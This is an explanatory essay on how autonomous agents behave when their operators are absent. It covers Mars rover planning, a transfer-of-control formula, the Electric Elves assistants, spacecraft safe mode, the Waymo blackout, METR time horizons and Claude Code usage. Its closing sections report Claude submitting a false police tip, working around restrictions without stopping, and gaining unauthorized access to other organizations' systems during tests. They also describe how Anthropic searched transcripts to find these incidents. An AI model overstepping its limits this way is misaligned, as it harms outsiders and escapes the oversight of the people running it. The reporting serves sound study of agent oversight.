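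JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers made minor changes, and only minor ones, before it was sent to Mars. In one place, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more finely.

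The benefit was in labor. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the engineers expect this method to cut route-planning time in half, an estimate based on two drives. Perseverance's robotics team needs the help, because it lost 25 people through layoffs, budget cuts and other departures in the period that *Roving on the Edge* covers, and could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts.

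Neither drive shortened the signal delay or let the rover go longer without instructions. Faster planning could occasionally save a sol by letting a team finish in time for an uplink it would otherwise miss, but route planning is only one part of a shift's work.

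## What should an agent do when its operator does not answer?

Even an agent with good software sometimes needs a decision from an operator who does not answer. Suppose a hospital delivery robot finds its corridor blocked and asks whether to take a longer route through a busy ward. If no reply comes, it can keep waiting, decide by itself, or ask someone else, such as a nearby nurse. It can also switch tasks in the meantime, for example by making another delivery first. A software agent that stops to ask permission has the same options.

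The best option depends on how much better the operator's decision would be than the agent's own, how soon an answer is likely to come, and how much harm the delay would do. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe combined these factors in a formula in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. They call the agent's plan a transfer-of-control strategy. It sets out when the agent asks a human to decide, how long it waits, and when it decides by itself.

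### The formula

The formula uses four functions of t, the time since the agent asked:

- H(t) is the expected quality of the human's decision, and A(t) that of the agent's. Quality takes into account both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.
- P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at each moment.
- W(t) is the cost of leaving the decision unmade until time t.

If the agent asks and then waits for as long as it takes, its expected utility (EU), meaning the average value of the result, is

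EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [H(t) − W(t)] dt

For each moment when an answer might come, the formula subtracts the loss caused by waiting from the value of the human's decision, weights the difference by how likely an answer is at that moment, and adds up the results.

An agent that asks, waits until time T and then decides alone has

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [A(T) − W(T)]

where S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T. The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the agent's own decision if none does.

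The agent can also gain time for its operator to answer, for example by postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. Waiting then does only as much harm as it would have done 15 minutes earlier, but the postponement itself does a fixed amount of harm because the other people have to change their plans.

### How long to wait

As an example, suppose a human's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 2. The example uses the same simple functions as the researchers' own illustration. The chance of a reply in the next minute stays constant for as long as the agent waits, and the cost of waiting grows exponentially:

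W(t) = ω × exp(ωt)

A larger ω means a more urgent decision. At ω = 0.2, the penalty for waiting is about 0.5 points after 5 minutes, 1.5 after 10 and 11 after 20.

The agent should keep waiting as long as the expected gain from another minute exceeds the added cost. The expected gain is the chance of a reply in that minute multiplied by 8, the difference in quality. Setting the gain equal to the added cost gives

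T = (1/ω) × ln(8 / (average reply time × ω²))

If the formula gives a negative number, the agent should decide immediately. The table uses two reply times from the researchers' office, where people took about five minutes to answer a message on their workstation and about an hour on a handheld device.

| Urgency (ω) | Best T if replies take 5 minutes on average | Best T if replies take 1 hour on average |
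|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 0.2 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.3 | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

The agent should wait less when the decision is more urgent or when the person is slower to reply. An extra minute of waiting does as much harm with a slow replier as with a fast one, but it is less likely to bring an answer.

At ω = 0.2, asking someone at a workstation and waiting up to 18 minutes is worth about 7 points more than deciding immediately. Asking someone on a handheld device is worth only 0.3 points more, because the reply has less than a 10% chance of arriving within the 6-minute wait. If interrupting that person does more than 0.3 points of harm, the agent should not ask.

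These time limits exist only because each minute of waiting does more harm than the last. If every minute did the same harm and the chance of a reply never changed, the agent would face the same choice in the hundredth minute as in the first, so an agent that was right to start waiting should never stop.

A long silence makes a reply less likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the operator is at a desk, where replies take five minutes on average, and a 20% chance that the operator has gone home. After 15 minutes of silence, the chance that the operator is at the desk has fallen to 17%. The agent may therefore have good reason to stop waiting, even if the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate.

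An agent can also benefit from postponing the deadline. At ω = 0.2, waiting from the 10th minute to the 20th adds 9.4 points of cost, but only 1.3 if the agent first postpones the deadline by 10 minutes. The researchers found that postponing helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, because the extra time is unnecessary if the operator answers quickly and wasted if the operator never answers.

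### The assistant that canceled meetings

The researchers developed the model after their office system, Electric Elves, went wrong. The system gave each member of their group a software assistant called Friday, which could postpone meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

In the first version, the agent Friday learned from its user's past choices when to act and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. Its developers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday would decide alone.

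That caused other problems. Pynadath's assistant canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Tambe's assistant canceled a meeting with the division director, and on another occasion volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. One assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

By the model, a five-minute limit works well if the assistant's decision is about as good as the user's, but badly if the user's is ten times better. The table gives the expected utilities that the researchers calculated for three situations:

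| Situation | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The numbers are so negative because the model assumes that costs grow exponentially, and no real meeting could do that much harm. The ranking is more informative. Asking first is clearly better than deciding alone for the small meetings, but no better for the large one if the user is away.

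The researchers built the second version on a Markov decision process, which looks ahead over possible events and calculates the best action in each situation. This version could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could also add their own rules, for example to stop Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or acting alone just before a meeting.

Ten people used this version of Friday between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were postponed or canceled, and Friday usually made at least half of the postponements on its own. It never repeated the first version's serious mistakes, and most of its errors were small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Some users began to arrive early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

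This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The people who built the system were among its users, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side. The new version often postponed a meeting before asking anyone, and the researchers report a near-perfect match between its behavior and the model's recommendations only after excluding those postponements.

A simpler test suggests that the method does not need to be complicated. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would give the next research presentation. Conditions varied little from one auction to the next, so the researchers replaced the Markov decision process with three lines of code that asked, waited and decided. On records of three past auctions, the short program closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the Markov decision process.

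The researchers also ran simulations in which an agent could ask between 3 and 25 others for a decision. In 70% of cases, the best plan handed over the decision more than once. If delay did little harm, the agent usually did best to ask the most competent decision-maker and wait, but if delay did a lot of harm, it did best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then act. More elaborate plans were useful mainly when the harm from delay was moderate.

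### The neglect curves again

The model can also reproduce the shape of the neglect curves from 2001 if neglect is treated as slow replies. A fully autonomous robot never waits for an answer, so its expected utility is A(0) − W(0) regardless of reply time, and its curve is flat. A teleoperated robot depends on the operator for everything, so its curve drops steeply as replies slow down.

The researchers assumed that delays do less harm when a robot follows waypoints, because it can keep driving for a while, and that human input is slightly less valuable, because the instructions are less detailed. Its curve therefore starts lower and falls more gently. They treated goal-setting as a way to gain time, since a robot that can choose its own waypoints needs the operator less often.

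The resulting graph looks much like the one from 2001. The match shows that the same mathematics can describe both neglect and unanswered questions. It does not confirm the researchers' theory, because the 2001 graph was only a drawing and they already had it when they chose their assumptions.

### Safe mode and lost links

Most machines follow a fixed rule, which engineers wrote in advance, rather than calculate how long to wait. The model helps explain when such a rule works.

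When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it typically enters safe mode. It shuts down everything it does not need, turns its solar panels toward the Sun, points an antenna toward Earth and waits for commands. The mission loses days of scientific work, but a spacecraft cruising between planets is usually no worse off after a week of waiting than after an hour.

Near a planet, the same rule can ruin a mission. New Horizons went into safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, when a message from Earth and the spacecraft's reply took about nine hours in total. Engineers had it working again within three days. A similar fault during the flyby could have made the spacecraft miss its main observations, because it could not stop or turn back. For maneuvers that cannot wait, such as braking into orbit, engineers often program a spacecraft to recover from a fault and carry on.

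Many spacecraft also switch to a backup receiver if no command arrives for a set period, on the assumption that the main receiver has failed. The timer that triggers the switch cannot detect whether the operators have simply not sent anything. In April 1978, controllers neglected to send Voyager 2 a command for about a week, and it switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. The main receiver failed for good soon after the spacecraft switched back to it, so the mission has depended on the faulty one ever since.

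Uncrewed aircraft cannot wait indefinitely, because they run out of fuel or battery power. An aircraft that loses its control link usually continues for a short time in case the link returns. It then follows a lost-link procedure, which might be to fly to a preset point, circle there while trying to reconnect, and then return to base or land. The aircraft usually does not complete its mission, and air traffic controllers may have to keep other aircraft away.

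The procedure becomes dangerous if conditions have changed since someone programmed it. A small drone that flies straight home may hit a building taller than its preset altitude, or run out of power against a headwind. If it took off from a boat, its landing place may have moved.

A drone that calculated its own best route might avoid some of these dangers, but nobody else would know where it was going. Controllers can clear the way for a drone if they know its procedure in advance. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed rule even when a calculated route would suit the individual drone better.

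### Will anyone notice a robot that has stopped?

A robot that stops and waits for help depends on someone noticing. *Attune* gives some early evidence about what draws people's attention. In its experiment, 12 people who did not work as operators each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views per robot. The robots did household tasks or searched a hallway for a missing person. An eye tracker recorded where each participant looked.

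The researchers found that people switched their gaze to a robot disproportionately often, given the time it spent on each activity, when it was making precise movements with its arm and gripper, and disproportionately rarely when it was driving or standing idle. One participant described being bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again once it seemed to have found something new.

If real operators behave the same way, they may be least likely to look at a robot that stops silently to wait for help. Such a robot would need an alarm or some other signal, as the robots in the earlier waypoint experiment did.

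People also differed in what they watched. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about which actions drew their gaze was 0.24 across all participants, but between 0.54 and 0.70 among those who watched the same kind of scene. The differences may not reflect lasting habits, since each person saw different video. Having to talk to the robots while watching may also have affected where participants looked. They could not intervene, so the experiment does not show how quickly anyone would have helped a stuck robot.

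### Driverless cars that ask for help

A driverless car that is unsure what to do generally stops and asks remote staff for help, according to Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025). The staff advise the car, which still does the driving. If they answer within seconds, the stop causes little delay. But a car waiting in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it, including ambulances.

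Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At that ratio, each car could take up only about 2% of an operator's time on average. That can work if cars seldom need help and do not all need it at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road.

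According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told city supervisors that the cars had performed well early in the blackout. More cars sent requests for help as the outage continued into the evening.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute, but 40 arrive. The queue grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 10 minutes. Stopped cars may also block others, which then need help themselves. Stanford CIS, a center for the study of technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff who treat each car separately may find it hard to clear such a jam.

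Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe anticipated part of this problem. Their model deals with one decision at a time, but they warned that a person given many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. By their formula, a car should wait less as replies slow down, whereas cars that always wait for an answer wait longer as the queue grows.

Waiting less is not necessarily safer, though. A car that wrongly enters a dark junction could kill someone, while one that waits usually only delays other people. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could often manage, but Waymo did not say how many followed a confirmation from staff, so the figure does not show how well the cars would have done alone.

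### Counting the stopped cars

In January 2026, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company would not say how many cars had stalled. Waymo later gave the state regulator some figures, which *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeated. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, and after 96% of these the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to retrieve it.

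KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both report that more than 1,500 cars stalled. That figure appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area and a car could stop more than once.

The remaining 4% is about 64 stops, which fits the company's count of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by emergency workers. The city, however, counted at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved a car.

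Even a few stopped cars caused serious delays. According to SFMTA, one blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. A stopped Waymo delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency workers 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. When the remote staff did not answer in time, the decision passed to firefighters, who had to leave their own work to move cars. The head of the city's emergency department complained that they were becoming "default roadside assistance".

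Waymo has not made public how long the cars blocked traffic, which would be the most useful figure for judging the rule. Its total counts a three-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. Waymo also said in its own filing that it could not always be certain that a stopped car had needed the help it received. Some cars may therefore have blocked the road while waiting for permission they did not need.

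The role of the mobile networks is also unclear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also disrupted the networks, and linked the stalled cars to a loss of contact with remote staff. Waymo mainly blames the number of requests. The cause matters because more staff would shorten a queue but could not help a car with no signal.

Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters went to the substation. The streets did not clear at once, and the city received most of its reports of blocked roads between 6 and 8 p.m.

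### What changed afterward

Waymo changed the rule that had caused the requests. Jain said the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the model's terms, this moves the cars from asking first to deciding alone, with better information. It also reduces the load on the staff who help the cars that still need it. But a car has to receive the message, so the change may not work if the mobile network fails first.

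The company also told supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added or commit to connecting its software to the city's warnings to avoid emergency scenes. Starting July 1, 2026, a state law required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

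These changes addressed dark traffic lights and slow phone lines, but the next problems had other causes. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock after more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual controls meant for emergency workers had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Koopman had already argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake.

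In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Less than a week later, the company agreed to pause before the next storm arrived, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026).

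Stopping the cars in advance keeps them from all sending help requests at once, but passengers lose their rides. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless cars off the road during major events could be only a short-term solution. He said a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to get to the hospital.

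## What happens when software agents run unattended?

A software agent built on a language model can write code or use websites for hours without instructions. Its user can check its work at any time and get a response within seconds, so neglect should be a smaller problem than it is for robots on Mars, whose radio signals have to cross space.

Neglect is in some ways a bigger problem with software agents than with robots. A neglected robot in the maze experiments stood still or wandered, and anyone who looked could see that it was making no progress. But a software agent that has misunderstood its task can keep producing work that looks finished. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what their users intend.

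### Errors that build on each other

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a payment page to an online shop. Early on, the agent wrongly assumes that all prices include tax. It then writes the checkout, invoices and refunds on that assumption. It bases the tests on the same assumption, so they all pass and don't reveal the mistake. The longer the programmer stays away, the more code will need to change.

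We can build a simple model of how the waste grows by assuming that the agent makes such an error at random, once every two hours on average, and that nothing it does afterward is usable until the programmer checks the work and corrects it.

| Time between checks | Average usable work | Share of work wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14 minutes | 6% |
| 1 hour | 47 minutes | 21% |
| 4 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes | 57% |
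| 8 hours | 1 hour 58 minutes | 75% |

An operator who stays away for eight hours instead of four gains only 14 minutes of usable work. A robot that stopped at its first error would lose just as much time but leave nothing to undo. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but nobody can recall an email that a customer has read.

The numbers are invented, and real agents catch some of their own mistakes. An agent with reliable tests written by someone else could go much longer between human checks. How long depends on the task, as a robot's neglect curve depends on the maze.

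### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of what agents can do alone in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of the people who succeed becomes the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

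chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^k)

Here k sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the time horizon, that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% success, which are shorter.

Horizons have risen quickly. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March already considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest value, which it credits to The Information, and reports that horizons now double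 about every 3.6 months.

| Model | When METR published the value | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | nearly 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The individual values are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. At the time, METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, so the last row of the table is based on a different set of tasks from the other rows.

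METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error matters less for forecasting AI progress than for deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight, which depends on the length of the horizon itself.

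The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent horizons are all above this range, so the finding mostly affects how impressive the early growth looks.

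### Why a time horizon is not a neglect time

According to METR, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long a skilled person needs to do it, not how long an agent can act by itself. Neglect time, by contrast, measures the time that passes while the operator is away. A 40-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that a user can leave an agent alone for 40 hours.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in one hour, and a user who returns after five hours finds it has been idle for four. If the agent went wrong in the first ten minutes, the user has lost the whole hour of work and may not know it.

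The success rate is also lower than most people would accept from an unattended agent. With k = 1 in the formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has an 80% chance of finishing a 10-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more short tasks.

A success rate of 50% can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Olsen and Goodrich's averaged neglect curves had the same weakness. A user who can tell these kinds of task apart can do far better than the average suggests, by leaving the agent alone on tasks it always completes and not starting it on tasks it always fails.

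METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of with automatic checks. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

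In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's measure with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios compare different kinds of tasks, so they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Crandall and colleagues' robots had a similar problem when they were moved from a simulator to a real building.

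Experimenters could measure an agent's neglect time by locking users out for random periods, as Crandall's group did with robots, and scoring how much usable progress the agent had made by the end of each period.

### What people do while an agent works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The data are usage records, so nobody assigned users to watch the agent or leave it. The study timed each "turn", from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

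Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. It rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that users were giving the agent less freedom than it could already handle.

Turn lengths are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is plausible. A turn can end early because the task was small, or run long while the user watches every line and so isn't neglecting the agent. Olsen and Goodrich's method of timing robots in ordinary use had a related flaw, because users who intervened early made a capable robot look less capable.

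Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Experienced users were moving from approving actions to watching for mistakes, much like the step from level five to level six on Sheridan's scale. If the user leaves, an agent that needs approval stops at its next action, while one with automatic approval carries on and may do harm. The study cannot show how many experienced users were watching and how many had left, but they interrupted more often, which suggests that many were paying attention.

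The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification, and as tasks became more complex it did so more often than users interrupted it. An absent user leaves all these questions unanswered. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 stops of each kind by cause, and the most common were these:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
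| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | The requirements changed | 5% |

An agent could handle some of these questions with a rule like the ones Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe devised for their office assistants. For example, if nobody chooses an approach within ten minutes, it might go ahead with the one that is easiest to reverse. But if the agent is missing a password, it should wait however long the user is gone, because it should not try to get in on its own.

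### Does human input improve the result?

The best evidence would come from a trial that gave the same agent the same tasks with and without a person to answer questions and correct mistakes, and measured the person's time. METR's tests resemble the unassisted half of that trial. Usage records include many cases of human help, but they cannot show what the agent would have done without it.

Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures do not show that human interventions hurt performance, because the models improved during those months, and a better model succeeds more often and needs less help, whether or not the help was useful. Claude also decided which sessions counted as successes, so the doubling depends on its judgment.

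In records of software that other companies built with Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human who was not there. In the robot experiments, human help was most valuable in cluttered surroundings, so software agents may be getting the least help on the tasks where it would be most useful. Anthropic's more innocent explanation is that nobody can approve every step when a task has hundreds, and that experienced users, who approve fewer actions, probably set the harder tasks.

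### How many agents can one person run?

The fan-out formula, NT / IT + 1, gives a first estimate of how many agents one user can run. If an agent works for 45 seconds and the user needs 15 seconds to read the result and reply, the user could run four agents. With 45-minute turns and five minutes of review, the user could run ten.

The second figure is probably too high, because someone has to check what the agent produced. After a robot drives alone for an hour, its operator only has to look at its position, but a coding agent that works for an hour may produce thousands of lines to read. If every five minutes of the agent's work take one minute to review, interaction time grows in proportion to neglect time. Fan-out then stays at six however long the agent can work, so longer turns would give the user longer breaks but wouldn't let them run more agents.

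Better tests and clearer summaries could shorten the review. Reading less carefully could too, but it would let more errors through while nominally raising the number of agents one user can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost far more time to problems they had not noticed than to queues, and a busy user has little reason to look at code that passes its tests.

The formula also assumes that the agents are independent. Two agents editing the same program can break each other's work, and both may miss the problem until someone combines the two versions. Turn lengths describe one agent at a time, so they cannot show how many agents a person can run well. To find that number, researchers would have to add agents until the total correct work stopped rising, as Olsen and Goodrich proposed for robots.

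### A false tip to the police

The problems described so far (idle time, wasted work and unfinished tasks) all reduce performance. An agent can also complete its task but cause harm that nobody notices for weeks.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

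Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model completed the task, so a neglect curve based on completed tasks would have shown no drop. A person watching the screen might have stopped the model before it sent the form, but the test was automated.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The spam filter kept the harm small, but if the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them it was false.

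Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes this case and several others. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

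The taxis in San Francisco stopped and waited for permission, so everybody behind them knew at once that something was wrong. An agent that gets past an obstacle on its own gives no such warning. It appears to its user to be doing well, and the people it has affected may not know it exists.

Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appear to be rare. In Anthropic's February study of nearly a million actions by software built with Claude, only 0.8% seemed irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and they are the ones where discovering a mistake late does the most damage.

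Searching the records afterward is slow and can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some that also involved internet access. In August, the company came across the missing transcripts, which led it to a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

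Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which would have taken a person more than 17 years at one a minute, day and night. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The false tip and the other cases that Anthropic considered less serious became known only through the October report.

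After those cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also began changing Claude's training to make further misbehavior less likely. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders even when nobody is watching, but it means testing agents without the live websites many of them will use.
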